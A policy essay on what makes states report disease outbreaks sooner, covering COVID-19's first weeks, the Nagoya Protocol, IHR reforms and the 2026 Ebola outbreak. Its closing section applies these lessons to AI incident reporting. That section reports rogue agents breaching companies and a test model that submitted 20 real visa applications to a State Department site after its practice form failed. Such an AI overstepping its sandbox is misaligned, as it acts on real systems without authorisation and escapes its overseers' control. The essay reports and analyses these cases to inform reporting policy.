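This is a clear improvement on 2006, when nobody had promised Indonesia any vaccine. But the supply contracts are untested, because there has been no influenza pandemic since 2009. A country with vaccine factories might keep the first doses for itself despite these contracts. The money is useful but modest. Even if the WHO had divided all of it among the 86 countries, each would have received about $4 million over fifteen years.

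It is harder to say whether countries now share viruses sooner. The WHO's headline figures count money, contracts and products, not the days between finding a virus and sending it. The framework also has no direct legal penalty for a country that refuses to share, as *Discussing the Drawbacks of the Implementation of Access and Benefit Sharing* points out. In the model of a government deciding whether to report an outbreak, the framework increases the aid that cooperation brings. But much of that aid is laboratories and training provided in advance, so a government that withheld one sample might lose little.

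*Message From the Head of the Pip Framework Secretariat, Anne Huvos* calls the framework the only functioning global system for sharing both pathogens and the benefits that come from using them. The framework covers only influenza viruses with pandemic potential, so it did not apply to the coronavirus that appeared in Wuhan in December 2019.

### COVID-19's first weeks

Chinese laboratories sequenced the new virus quickly, but the authorities then restricted what the laboratories could publish. Most of the dates below come from two investigations, Caixin's *How Early Signs of a SARS-Like Virus Were Spotted, Spread, and Throttled* (2020) and the Associated Press's *China delayed releasing coronavirus information for days at start of outbreak* (2020). The entry for 28 December comes from the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *E&C Investigation Reveals China’s Lack of COVID-19 Transparency*,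 in which Republican members of the US Congress describe documents they obtained from the US health department.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 December 2019 | Vision Medicals, a company in Guangzhou, has sequenced most of the genome and phones the patient's doctor |
| 28 December | A researcher in Beijing submits a nearly complete genome to GenBank, a public American database |
| 30 December | Doctors in Wuhan warn colleagues, and their messages spread online |
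| 31 December | The WHO hears about the outbreak |
| 1 January 2020 | A provincial official tells a genomics company to stop testing and destroy its samples |
| 2 January | The Wuhan Institute of Virology has the complete genome |
| 3 January | The National Health Commission forbids laboratories to publish and orders them to hand over or destroy samples |
| 5 January | Two more government laboratories and a team in Shanghai have the genome |
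| 9 January | The authorities announce that a new coronavirus is the cause |
| 11 January | The Shanghai team publishes the genome |
| 12 January | Government laboratories publish theirs |
| 20 January | The authorities confirm that the virus spreads between people |

A commercial laboratory in Beijing wrongly identified the virus as SARS, and on 30 December several doctors, including Li Wenliang, passed the result on so that colleagues would protect themselves. The authorities punished Li and at least two others for "spreading rumors". Li caught the disease from a patient and died about five weeks after his warning.

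Officials later said the commission issued its order of 3 January to prevent an accidental release of an unknown virus and to have four state laboratories identify it at the same time, so that the results would be consistent. The risk of a release is a good reason to move samples to secure laboratories, though the order did not name any that could receive them. It does not justify keeping a genome secret, because sequence data cannot infect anyone. The need for consistent results could justify a wait of a few days, but three government laboratories had the genome by 5 January and published it only after Zhang Yongzhen's team in Shanghai had done so without waiting for the authorities.

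Scientific rivalry may also have played a part. The Associated Press blames competition within China's public health system as well as tight controls on information. On 9 January, CIDRAP's *Pressure builds on China to share info on new coronavirus* (2020) reported rumours that Chinese researchers were preparing journal articles about the virus. If so, some may have had their own reasons to wait, although the commission's order would have stopped them from publishing anyway.

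Zhang published the genome nine days after a government laboratory first completed one. In Thailand, scientists who had found a coronavirus in a traveller from Wuhan had no Chinese sequence to compare it with. According to the Associated Press, the outbreak grew by a factor of 100 to 200 between 2 and 30 January. If it grew at a steady rate, cases doubled roughly every four days and multiplied by about four to six during those nine days. Publishing the genome on 2 January would have let other countries build tests and start on vaccines sooner, though it would not have prevented all of that growth.

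The silence about how the virus spread may have done more harm than the delay in releasing the genome. After sequencing the virus by 5 January, Zhang warned the commission that it was probably infectious. Officials did not publicly confirm that it spread between people until 15 days later, shortly before the Lunar New Year holiday. After the genome was released, China took at least two more weeks to give the WHO detailed data on patients. WHO officials complained privately, but they thought China was technically meeting its obligations under international law.

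Secrecy was not the only problem, since a nearly complete genome had reached GenBank, an American database, two weeks before Zhang published. According to the Press Herald, GenBank's reviewers found the submission incomplete, asked the researcher for more annotations and got no answer. They deleted it from their queue on 16 January. The commission's order may explain the researcher's silence, but nobody has established that. The American government seems not to have known what it had. The case resembles the Medicare breach, in which OpenAI's warning went unread in a public inbox, except that GenBank's staff had no reason to expect a warning.

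### The Nagoya Protocol

China's orders came from health officials during an outbreak. Other countries have permanent laws that give the state control over samples. Many of these laws are based on the Nagoya Protocol, an addition to the biodiversity treaty that governments adopted in 2010 and that took effect in 2014. The protocol had 139 parties by June 2023, according to *Application of the Nagoya Protocol to veterinary pathogens* (Horsington, Abbeloos and colleagues, 2023).

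Before a foreign laboratory or company does research on genetic material from a state's territory, the Protocol lets the state require it to explain its plans, get the state's consent and agree on terms, such as royalties, training or access to a resulting vaccine. The laboratory or company asks a national contact office which rules apply, then negotiates with the responsible authority. That could be the environment ministry, the health ministry or another body, and in some countries several ministries claim the right to decide.

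Seventy-seven of the parties have access rules that cover microorganisms. These rules usually apply to developing a vaccine from a virus, but often not to simply identifying the virus. Some countries also apply their laws to genetic sequences, so those laws somewhat resemble data localization laws for genomes.

Article 8(b) requires states to "pay due regard" to present or imminent emergencies that threaten health, and lets them consider the need for fast access. It doesn't oblige them to waive negotiations, and the Protocol gives no guidance on how to apply the article. A laboratory with an urgent request therefore depends on whether the country has written its own emergency procedure.

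There is decent evidence that these laws have delayed some sharing. GISAID's *Report on the Public Health Implications of Nagoya Protocol* (2019) describes several cases in late 2018 in which national influenza centres in Southeast Asia and South America had to delay sending seasonal flu viruses, despite a long record of sending them on time. IFPMA (2019), which represents drug companies, cited reports from WHO laboratories that some countries had stopped sending such samples altogether. The 2011 influenza framework did not help because it does not cover seasonal flu. Even a short delay can matter, since a sample is much less useful once experts have chosen the strains for the next vaccine.

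Horsington and colleagues report a similar problem with foot-and-mouth disease, which affects livestock. They say slow access to field samples disrupts the production of new vaccines.

Most of these sources have an interest in easier access. IFPMA's members make vaccines, GISAID runs a database for sharing virus sequences, and several of Horsington's co-authors work for vaccine manufacturers. Their accounts establish that the problem exists, but none gives an average delay in days, so they don't show how large it is.

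Two better-known cases are weaker evidence against the Protocol itself. In 2016, Brazil's access laws restricted foreign researchers' use of Zika virus samples and data. But Brazil had such laws before the Protocol took effect in 2014, so national law was mainly to blame. Negotiations became unnecessary when the virus reached Puerto Rico, a US territory where American researchers could collect it. Saudi Arabia's sovereignty claim over the MERS coronavirus, which Horsington and colleagues say prevented the sharing of samples, also began before the Protocol took effect.

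### The Pandemic Agreement's missing annex

The WHO's members have tried to replace such case-by-case negotiations with a general agreement. On 20 May 2025 they adopted the Pandemic Agreement, which the WHO describes as legally binding. They could not agree on how to share pathogens and the products made from them, so they left that for a separate annex. *WHO delays pandemic treaty amid pathogen-sharing dispute* (Ananthan, 2026) reports that the agreement can't take effect without the annex.

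The annex would extend the idea behind the influenza framework to other pathogens that could cause a pandemic. Countries would share samples and genetic sequences quickly and get fair access to vaccines, tests and treatments. Negotiators missed their first deadline, the May 2026 assembly, and got more time.

In September, WHO member states were still discussing which pathogens the annex should cover, whether to exclude influenza, what a country must do when it detects a pathogen, and which laboratories and databases should take part. *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026), written for the advocacy group Third World Network, describes the talks as calm but slow. A few delegations told the group there was no reason to rush, given the stakes.

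Anne-Claire Amprou, France's ambassador for global health, joined the leadership of the talks in November (Cullinan, 2026, *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*). That month's session ended without a finished text. Governments restated their aim of completing it for the assembly in May 2027 (WHO, 2026, *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*). The agreement is therefore still not in force as of early December 2026, almost seven years after Zhang published the genome.

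Influenza was probably the easier case, because flu vaccine manufacturers sell their product every year and depend on the WHO's laboratories, which gives them a steady reason to pay. A company has no sales to protect from a disease that hasn't appeared yet, and may be reluctant to promise a share of a vaccine it might never make.

### Which claims a better deal can resolve

Indonesia's claim was mainly a bargaining position. The country announced what it was withholding and what it wanted, and it went on reporting human cases. A state could also use bargaining to hide an outbreak, for instance by demanding terms it knows nobody will accept. Continued reporting is some evidence against this, because a government that wants to hide an outbreak has little reason to keep announcing cases.

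The 2011 framework met part of Indonesia's demand by giving poorer countries a new claim on vaccines. But it covered only one kind of virus and took more than four years, far too long to help during an outbreak. Such an agreement has to be in place before an outbreak starts, which is the best argument for finishing the Pandemic Agreement's annex.

China's orders in January 2020 look much more like secrecy. The authorities may have been sincerely concerned about biosafety, but they also silenced doctors and kept finished genomes from the WHO, and they asked for nothing that another country could have supplied. A guaranteed share of future vaccines would probably not have changed the commission's decision. The delay ended when Zhang decided to publish the genome, and the government laboratories released theirs within a day.

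Brazil's Zika restrictions came largely from a law on genetic resources that worked badly in an epidemic, and there is no sign that Brazil was trying to hide the disease. The restrictions therefore fit neither description well. Better terms might speed up such negotiations a little, but an automatic emergency exemption would help more because nobody would have to negotiate. Article 8(b) of the Nagoya Protocol lets countries write one but doesn't require it.

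## What made states report outbreaks sooner?

Outbreaks become public sooner than they did in the 1990s mainly because people detect them sooner. Governments also seem more willing to report them, and the best-supported reason is that they can no longer count on keeping an outbreak secret. Offering cheap vaccine to countries that report has encouraged reporting of at least one disease. Attempts to stop other countries from overreacting to reports have mostly failed.

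Chan and colleagues measured the improvement in 2010, in the study behind the regional averages that Adhiambo reported. In 1996 the median outbreak was 29.5 days old when someone discovered it and 40 days old when someone announced it publicly. By 2009 the medians had fallen to 13.5 and 19 days. The wait for a public announcement therefore shrank by 21 days, and faster discovery accounts for about 16 of them. That leaves roughly five days for everything that persuades people to speak up once they know. (As with the regional averages, this subtraction is only a rough guide.)

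The main changes since the 1990s affect different terms of the reporting model: aid (B), the benefit of early control (S), the chance of exposure (p), the extra cost of being caught (D) and the reporting penalty (C).

| Change | When | Effect in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Electronic monitoring of unofficial sources | From 1994 | Raises p |
| The WHO's power to share unofficial reports | Agreed 2005, in force 2007 | Raises p |
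| Duty to report any serious event within 24 hours | Agreed 2005, in force 2007 | Raises D |
| Vaccine for countries that document a meningitis epidemic | From 1996 | Raises B |
| More laboratories and trained staff | Gradual | The government faces the choice earlier, and S is larger |
| Limits on travel and trade restrictions | Since 1951, rewritten in 2005 | Should lower C |

### Unofficial sources

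ProMED-mail began sending outbreak news to its subscribers in 1994. In 1997 the WHO and Canada's public health agency set up the Global Public Health Intelligence Network (GPHIN), which searches online media in several languages for signs of disease.

Under the old IHR, the WHO needed confirmation from the government concerned before it could tell anyone about an outbreak. *Empowered by Information* (Ge, 2025) describes how this worked during SARS. On 27 November 2002, GPHIN alerted the WHO to a possible influenza outbreak in southern China. The WHO asked the Chinese government for information, but the government dismissed the request. The WHO asked again on 10 February 2003, after reports in the Hong Kong media, and this time China confirmed the outbreak. The WHO issued its first global alert on 12 March, 105 days after GPHIN's message.

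The WHO could have said little in November, since nobody outside China knew the disease was new. But it could have asked hospitals in Hong Kong and Hanoi to watch for unusual pneumonia.

The 2005 IHR gave the WHO a procedure for such cases. WHO's *Notification to States Parties of amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024) reproduces the text with later changes marked. In its original form, the procedure had four steps:

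1. The WHO assesses a report from any source, such as a newspaper or a doctor, and passes it to the government concerned.
2. The government must reply within 24 hours and supply whatever information it has.
3. The WHO offers to help investigate.
4. If the government declines, the WHO may tell other countries what it knows, provided the risk is serious enough.

In the earlier example, a government that put the chance of exposure at 40% hid the outbreak, and one that put it at 70% reported it. The new procedure could plausibly raise a government's estimate by that much if the foreign press had already covered its outbreak.

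Unofficial reporting helps less with outbreaks that only insiders know about. The WHO must share unofficial information with governments and may keep the source confidential only where this is "duly justified". A doctor who has seen how the authorities in Wuhan treated Li Wenliang might want a firmer promise of confidentiality before reporting an outbreak to the WHO.

### Ge's model of the reform

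Ge, a political scientist at IE University, built a formal model of how the WHO's new power changes a government's decision whether to report an outbreak. The model has three players: the government, the WHO, and the powerful countries that can send help or impose bans. The government and the WHO know whether the outbreak is severe, but the other countries must infer this from what those two tell them.

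The other countries' response depends on α, which measures how closely their politics and economies are tied to those of the country with the outbreak. It runs from 0 (isolated) to 1 (fully integrated). Once they know that an outbreak is severe, they choose this much help (m) and this strong a ban (b):

m = (1 + α) / γ

b = (1 − α) / λ

Here γ measures the cost of providing help, and λ measures the cost of imposing bans. Ge assumes γ is larger because bans are cheaper and more popular with voters. Countries with close ties get more help and weaker bans, since cutting off a major partner hurts both sides.

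The government's loss from a severe outbreak is 1 if the outbreak stays secret and 1 − m + b if other countries learn of it. The government therefore reports willingly only if the benefit of their help, m, is at least as large as the harm from their bans, b. This is true when α is at least (γ − λ) / (γ + λ).

Suppose γ is 4 and λ is 2, which puts the threshold for α at one third. If a well-connected country with an α of 0.6 reports an outbreak, it gains 0.4 from help and loses 0.2 to bans. Its total loss is 0.8, compared with 1 if the outbreak stays secret, so it reports. An isolated country with an α of 0.1 would gain 0.275 from help and lose 0.45 to bans. Its total loss would be 1.175, so it would rather keep the outbreak secret.

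The WHO then decides whether to tell other countries anyway. In the model, it values both help and bans because both contain the disease, so exposing the isolated country's outbreak is worth 0.275 + 0.45 = 0.725 to it. But overriding a government also does the WHO political harm. If that harm is 1, as it might have been before the reform, the WHO stays silent and the outbreak remains secret. If the reform cuts the harm to zero, the WHO tells other countries. The isolated government then loses 1.175 whatever it does, plus a little reputation if the WHO has to contradict it, so it reports the outbreak itself.

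The model predicts that the reform makes isolated countries report more and does not affect well-connected ones, which already reported. The improvement is coercive, because the isolated country in the example ends up 0.175 worse off than when it kept its outbreak secret.

The least realistic assumption is that the WHO welcomes travel bans. It usually advises against them, arguing that they push travellers towards unmonitored crossings. If the WHO valued only the help, its gain from speaking would fall from 0.725 to 0.275. The main prediction would still hold if the WHO faced no political penalty for overriding a government, but a fairly small penalty would make it stay silent again.

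### The evidence from outbreak notices

To test the prediction, Ge collected 2,874 of the WHO's Disease Outbreak News notices, published between January 1996 and May 2020, and counted them by country and year. The data cover 151 countries up to 2019. Countries averaged about one notice a year, though almost three-quarters of the country-years had none. China had the highest count, with 75 notices in 2003, nearly all about SARS.

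Ge measured a country's isolation by how much its votes in the UN General Assembly differed from those of the United States. Ge then compared how much reporting changed after 2005 in more and less isolated countries, controlling for trade, income, population and type of government. Reporting by the more isolated countries rose relative to the others, and the two groups' reporting had not been diverging before 2005.

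The size of the effect depends heavily on the statistical model. Ge's measure is the number of notices plus one, which allows for zeros. For each extra point of distance from the United States, this measure increases by about 8% in the simplest model and by 38% in the model that lets each country follow its own trend. For a country that would otherwise have had one notice a year, that means about 0.15 more notices in the first model and about 0.77 more in the second. Both estimates are statistically significant.

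Ge checked several rival explanations. The result held after Ge controlled for outbreaks in a separate medical database, in case isolated countries had worse outbreaks after 2005. Isolated countries also had fewer notices per outbreak, so the result doesn't come from them sending more updates about the same outbreaks. Controlling for hospital beds and basic sanitation didn't change the result either, though these are crude measures of a country's ability to spot a disease. An earlier version in *Empowered by Information* (Ge 2022) included a placebo test that counted outbreaks instead of notices, and the pattern disappeared.

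Two further results fit the idea that governments were responding to the threat of bans. The increase was largest for diseases that frighten travellers, and smaller for vaccine-preventable diseases such as cholera and polio. It also appeared among countries that voted differently from the United States, Britain, France and Germany, but not among those that voted differently from China or Russia.

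Even so, the study doesn't show that the new legal power caused all of this increase. The WHO writes the notices, and after the reform it could publish one without a government's consent, which would raise the count even if governments behaved as before. Ge removed notices that gave no sign of government cooperation, and the result remained. The timing is a harder problem, because the rise began in 2005, when countries agreed on the rules, but the rules took effect only in June 2007. Ge suggests that governments had already learned from SARS that the WHO might bypass them. That may well be right, but then the WHO's conduct in 2003 explains an unknown share of the rise.

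The notices also measure how often outbreaks reached the WHO's website, not how quickly. The study would count it as a success if a government that used to hide outbreaks permanently now admitted them after two months.

### A clear duty to report

By the 1990s the 1969 IHR covered only three diseases, which gave governments an easy reason to keep quiet about a new one. The 2005 IHR replaced the list with a decision chart, known as Annex 2. Four diseases always require notification: smallpox, polio caused by a wild virus, human influenza of a new subtype, and SARS. For anything else that might concern other countries, including a disease of unknown cause, officials answer four questions:

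- Is the effect on public health serious?
- Is the event unusual or unexpected?
- Is there a significant risk that it will spread abroad?
- Is there a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade?

A state must notify if it answers yes to at least two of the questions. The last question makes the fear of being penalized for reporting a reason to report.

The government then has 24 hours from its assessment of the event to notify the WHO, so a slow or reluctant ministry can delay the assessment and still meet the deadline. Another article partly closes this gap by requiring a country that finds an infected traveller or contaminated goods from abroad to inform the WHO within 24 hours, as far as practicable. If a government delays its assessment, another country may report the outbreak first.

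Governments face no formal penalty for breaking the rule, so in the reporting model it raises D only to the extent that a government cares about being seen to break its word. The rule may also help a health minister win an argument with a trade minister, although that is hard to measure.

There is little good evidence of the duty's separate effect, because the duty and the WHO's power to share unofficial reports took effect on the same day. Ge treats the power as the main cause because the WHO has little money to reward or punish anyone, but this is a starting assumption of the study, not a result. Ge also cites Davies, who found that East Asian governments were giving the WHO information about human cases of H5N1 soon after SARS, before the duty bound them.

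Governments have sometimes reported close to the deadline, as South Africa did with omicron. In other cases, formal notice can lag behind public announcements. In May 2026 the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC) and Uganda both declared outbreaks of Bundibugyo virus disease, a form of Ebola. WHO was still following up with the two countries about the official IHR notification after both had announced the disease publicly and WHO had declared an international emergency (WHO, 2026).

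### Vaccine for countries that report

The strongest evidence that rewards encourage reporting comes from a study of meningitis in Africa, where reporting fell under Saudi Arabia's vaccination rules for pilgrims and rose once reports could bring cheap vaccine. Laxminarayan and colleagues had data for 1966–2002 and ran their main test on the years from 1980. For each year, they gave a country a score of 1 if it reported meningitis after reporting none the year before, −1 if it reported none after reporting some, and 0 otherwise. They left out 1988 and 1996, when the rules changed partway through the year, and compared the average scores in the three remaining periods.

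| | Meningitis | Measles | Meningitis relative to measles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under the Saudi rules, 1989–1995 | −5.0 (1.7) | −1.6 (1.3) | −3.4 (2.1) |
| With vaccine supply, 1997–2002 | +6.2 (1.8) | −0.4 (1.0) | +6.6 (2.0) |

The figures are changes in the yearly trend, in percentage points of all countries, with standard errors in brackets. With 54 countries, five points is a little under three countries a year and six points is a little over three. If the vaccine effect lasted throughout 1997–2002, it would have added about 20 countries, a large change for a programme that dealt with one disease. By the time of the study, the group had supplied nearly 30 million doses.

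The study also tested the pilgrimage explanation in a second way, but the result is of little use. The Saudi rules should have mattered most in countries that send many pilgrims, and the estimated fall was larger in countries with a Muslim population (5.4 points a year) than in the others (2.4 points). But the second estimate came from only six countries and had a standard error of 5.9 points, so the true change there could easily have been zero or twice as large as in the Muslim countries.

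Laxminarayan and colleagues conclude that incentives like these are likely to matter more in the long run than help with surveillance. They did not measure surveillance aid, however, so their data can't confirm this. Like Ge, they counted whether countries reported, not how soon. But the design of the vaccine scheme suggests that it also encouraged speed. To qualify, a country had to show that weekly cases in a district had crossed an epidemic threshold, which required counting cases every week.

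The scheme worked partly because a suitable vaccine existed and states had to report outbreaks to get it. Bundibugyo virus disease had no licensed vaccine or specific treatment in May 2026, so the DRC could expect only money and staff in return for reporting it. Even the money was uncertain. The head of the Africa Centres for Disease Control and Prevention (Africa CDC), the African Union's health agency, complained of broken promises, and Think Global Health's *Charting Ebola Responses* (2026) notes the agency's claim that pledges had fallen from $500 million to $290 million within a week. A government that expects pledges to shrink will count only part of the promised aid when it decides whether to report the next outbreak.

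### Faster detection

A government has to detect an outbreak before it can report it. Many countries now measure their speed against the 7-1-7 target, which the WHO developed with the non-profit Resolve to Save Lives. It allows seven days to detect a suspected outbreak, one day to notify the responsible health authority, and seven days to complete the first responses, such as laboratory confirmation and patient isolation.

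*Early Action Review of Detection, Notification, and Response Timeliness* (Kayiwa, Bbuye and colleagues, 2026) cites an assessment of 41 health events in five countries. The countries met the detection target in 54% of these events, the notification target in 71% and the response target in 49%. They met the notification target most often, which is some evidence against the view that officials usually withhold bad news. However, this target covers only notification within the country, so a government could meet it every time without telling the WHO.

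The 2026 Ebola outbreak allows a rough comparison, because the same virus reached two countries with very different capacities. A patient from the DRC brought it into Uganda on 8 May, entered a private hospital in Kampala on 11 May and died on 14 May, the day a community leader alerted the head of Uganda's health services. Detection therefore took six days. Notification followed the same day, and Uganda completed the first responses two days later. Uganda had confirmed 20 cases by 8 July, and only five of those people had caught the disease inside the country.

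This was a good performance, although most of the people who assessed it worked for Uganda's health ministry or its partners. Uganda had almost two decades of practice with such diseases. According to Resolve to Save Lives' *How Uganda improved its Ebola response in just three years*, it took ten days to detect an Ebola outbreak it declared in January 2025, less than one day to report it and one day to respond. Uganda also had some luck in 2026, because it had heard informally about suspected cases across the border.

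The DRC took much longer. The first known patient, a health worker, fell ill on about 24 April. The WHO received an alert about an unknown, deadly illness on 5 May, after four health workers had died within four days. An investigation team examined the affected areas on 13 May, and a laboratory in the capital confirmed the virus a day or two later. The WHO called this a "critical four-week detection gap", although the dates it gave are 19 days apart. Within days, it said the outbreak had probably begun two months earlier, which would make the gap longer than four weeks, as Reuters reported in *Ebola likely circulating in Congo for 2 months* (2026).

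None of the known causes of this delay involves a government hiding an outbreak. The usual rapid test for Ebola does not reliably detect the Bundibugyo species, and the first 20 samples came back negative. Staff had to send samples from a conflict zone in the east to Kinshasa. Clinicians mistook early cases for more common illnesses. Think Global Health mentions another possible cause, cuts to American foreign aid that critics have blamed for weakening surveillance, but nobody has shown how many days the cuts added to the delay.

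The DRC had 246 suspected cases when the outbreak became public, about five times as many as the West African epidemic had when health officials announced it in 2014. WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) reports 11,613 confirmed cases and 5,678 deaths in the DRC by 17 November. A stricter reporting duty would have changed very little during the weeks when nobody knew which disease it was.

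### Limits on travel and trade bans

Since 1951, the international rules have been designed to control disease with as little disruption to trade as possible. Under the 2005 IHR, a country may go further than the WHO recommends only if its measures are based on scientific evidence and are no more restrictive than reasonable alternatives. If it refuses entry to travellers or seriously delays them, it must send the WHO its reasons within 48 hours. The WHO can ask it to reconsider.

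The country can then decline to follow the WHO's recommendations, because the IHR defines them as "non-binding advice" and provides no penalty for ignoring them. Worsnop's studies of the 2009 and 2014 outbreaks found that about a quarter of states ignored them, and governments behaved much the same way in 2026.

The WHO declared an international emergency on 17 May and advised every country against closing borders or restricting travel and trade. The next day the United States barred most foreigners who had been in the DRC, Uganda or South Sudan within the past 21 days (CDC, *What Travelers Need to Know About Returning to the United States*, 2026), although South Sudan had not recorded a case. By 28 May, 15 countries had imposed travel restrictions, according to Cullinan's *Africa CDC Chief Condemns Ebola Travel Restrictions and Broken Aid Promises* (2026).

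Uganda faced air travel restrictions over Ebola even though it had met every 7-1-7 target. Its government called the restrictions "unfair", according to The Standard's *Uganda slams unfair Ebola air travel restrictions* (2026). The complaint is weaker because Uganda had closed its own border with the DRC against the WHO's advice, as the German broadcaster DW reported. A government can think that bans are generally harmful and still want one when the outbreak is in a neighbouring country.

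Private companies, which the IHR does not bind directly, add to the penalty. The Dutch airline KLM cancelled its flights to Entebbe, Uganda's main airport, because some countries' rules also applied to crew members who had recently been there. Brussels Airlines kept its schedule but had to rearrange its crews for the same reason, according to Polity's *Countries tighten travel rules as Ebola risk rises* (2026). A ban by one country can therefore reduce flights to several others.

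Not everyone overreacted. A European Commission spokesperson saw no evidence that extra border measures were necessary. The WHO's advice may also influence voters somewhat. Ge cites a study in which guidance against bans weakened public support for them, but also a review that found the WHO's past travel advice unclear and inconsistent, so better advice might reduce the penalty a little. Völkerrechtsblog, a blog on international law, traces the 2026 bans to a structural weakness in the IHR, which better wording alone would not repair.

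A lesser-known provision gives governments some protection when they report an outbreak. After a state officially notifies the WHO, the WHO generally must not share the information with all other countries until it has declared an emergency, it has confirmed international spread, or one of a few other conditions is met. Information from unofficial sources has no such protection, so a government that reports first can get some help from the WHO before all other countries are told. The protection lasts only while the outbreak is small and contained, but that is when a report is most useful.

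### The 2024 amendments

The WHO's member states amended the IHR in June 2024, and the amendments took effect for most countries on 19 September 2025. They make several changes to the reporting model, most of them small.

The WHO's power to expose an outbreak is now slightly firmer. If a government refuses help and the risk is serious enough, the WHO "should" tell other countries, where the old text said "may". It must still take the government's views into account. A government with too little information to complete the decision chart "should" now keep the WHO informed, which used to be optional.

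The amendments may also make aid more valuable. The WHO must now work to remove barriers to fair access to vaccines, tests and treatments, and countries agreed on a new financing mechanism. However, the access duty begins only once the WHO has declared an international emergency, so it gives states little extra reason to report a small outbreak that may never become one. A new committee will review how well countries apply the rules, but it is expressly non-punitive, so the consequences of being caught hardly change. The WHO's recommendations remain non-binding.

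The WHO's director-general can now also declare a "pandemic emergency", a higher level of alarm. The Bundibugyo outbreak was an early occasion to use it, but the director-general declared only an ordinary emergency, according to WHO's *First meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026). The outbreak did not test the stronger wording on exposure, because the DRC accepted the WHO's help.

The United States formally rejected the amendments on 18 July 2025, one day before the deadline for most countries (HHS, *The United States Rejects Amendments to International Health Regulations*, 2025). Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. and Secretary of State Marco Rubio said the decision protected American sovereignty. They also argued that the amendments' vague terms could lead to responses focused on "political issues like solidarity" instead of fast action (Dawn, *US rejects WHO global pandemic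 response accord*).

The sovereignty objection seems inconsistent with the text, which affirms each state's right to make its own health laws and gives the WHO no power to order a lockdown or a travel ban. The complaint about vagueness is more reasonable, since states can disagree about who owes what to whom under words such as "equitable". The rejection does not itself cancel the 24-hour rule, which dates from 2005. It probably does more damage to the promise of aid, because a promise of fair access to vaccines is weaker without one of the countries that make the most of them.

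### How much each change explains

If about 16 of the 21 days gained between 1996 and 2009 came from earlier discovery, better detection probably explains most of the improvement. Detection depends on more than laboratories. GPHIN and ProMED-mail can reveal outbreaks that a government has missed as well as ones it has hidden, and the spread of the internet and mobile phones would have helped with both even without the revised IHR.

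The regional results are even harder to explain by laboratories alone. Chan and colleagues found a statistically significant improvement in discovery in only one WHO region, the Western Pacific, which includes China and Vietnam. SARS had frightened governments there into spending more on surveillance, and they had also learned from it how damaging concealment could be. Both effects would speed up discovery, because a government that no longer wants to hide outbreaks has more reason to look for them.

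Of the changes that made states more willing to report, exposure has the broadest evidence behind it and vaccine supply has the cleanest. Ge's study covers most diseases and most of the world, but can't fully separate the effect of the WHO's new power from that of the memory of SARS. The meningitis study has a control disease and two changes in opposite directions, but covers only one disease on one continent. The 24-hour duty may have helped by giving the WHO and the press a standard for calling a report late, but how much it helped on its own is unknown. The limits on travel and trade bans explain almost none of the improvement, since governments have kept imposing the bans.

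Greater openness might even cause the figures to overstate progress. If governments now find small outbreaks early and report them, when they once would have ignored or hidden them, the median delay falls even if governments report major outbreaks no sooner. The median could also understate progress, because poor countries that used to miss outbreaks entirely may now find them late, which raises the median.

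## Would the same incentives work for AI incidents?

Some of the same incentives would probably work for AI incidents, but their relative importance would differ. Governments became more willing to report outbreaks largely because they could no longer count on keeping them secret, whereas the public may never hear about an AI incident that a company doesn't disclose. Precise reporting duties and lighter penalties for companies that come forward therefore matter more for AI than they did for disease. Localization laws affect what a warning can contain more than the incentive to send one, and a carefully written alert leaves out most of the data they restrict.

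### How AI incidents differ from outbreaks

A company usually knows about an AI incident before any government does. A health ministry deciding whether to report an outbreak has to think about deaths among its own citizens. OpenAI's decision about the Medicare breach concerned a foreign website, and an earlier warning would mainly have helped Australians. In the reporting model, S (the loss the reporter avoids through early control) is therefore small for a company, unless a law makes it pay for damage abroad.

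An AI incident may also leave no visible victims. A hidden cholera outbreak eventually fills hospitals, but a thief can copy a model's weights and leave the originals in place. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) compares reporting systems in nine American industries and cites an estimate that near misses in medicine are up to 300 times as common as events that cause harm. If AI is similar, most of the events worth learning from will harm nobody, so nobody will have a reason to complain.

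The facts in an AI incident report can be dangerous or commercially valuable. Unlike a description of cholera symptoms, which doesn't help anyone spread cholera, a description of how somebody got past a model's safeguards can help the next attacker. It may also teach a rival company something about how the model works.

Governments have less reason to show restraint after an AI incident than after a disease outbreak, because few countries host frontier developers. Any country can have an outbreak, so a government that bans another country's exports this year may want leniency next year, although that prospect has not stopped the bans. Most countries will only ever receive AI warnings, so they gain little from a mutual promise not to punish whoever reports. But they do have bargaining power, because developers want access to their markets.

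### Who could expose a hidden incident?

Information about AI incidents also comes from unofficial sources. According to a policy brief from the research organization GovAI, *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, the public learned of the recent incidents from independent researchers, companies that rogue agents had breached, government evaluators and the developers themselves. Exposure of one incident may also prompt a company to admit to others. On 16 September, less than two weeks after the press reported on the German wiki site, OpenAI disclosed six more incidents and introduced a new internal reporting process (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). The timing doesn't prove that publicity was the reason.

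Victims are less reliable witnesses when they can't tell that an AI was involved. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a model that Anthropic was testing on a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications there in May and August. The department had all 20 forms, but an incomplete form from an AI agent looks much like one from a careless person. Anthropic itself reported the episode to the government.

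GovAI recommends more reliable ways to trace an agent's actions to its developer. If agents had carried a label that websites could read, the State Department would have had its own evidence of whose agent had visited. Such labels would raise the chance of exposure (p) for accidents, though a criminal would remove them.

Ordinary users are unlikely to report AI incidents to a government. Wei and Heim cite a European Commission poll in which 81% of consumers with a product problem reported it to the retailer or service provider, 26% to the manufacturer and only 10% to a government agency. A chatbot's developer is often also its service provider, so most complaints would go to a company that has a reason not to disclose them.

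Employees see more than anyone outside the company. California and the EU both give some of them whistleblower protection, which *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) summarizes for laboratory staff. California's SB 53 protects disclosures to the state attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, but it does not mention foreign governments. An engineer in San Francisco who knew about a breach in Canberra could therefore safely tell California's attorney general but might not be protected if they told the Australian government.

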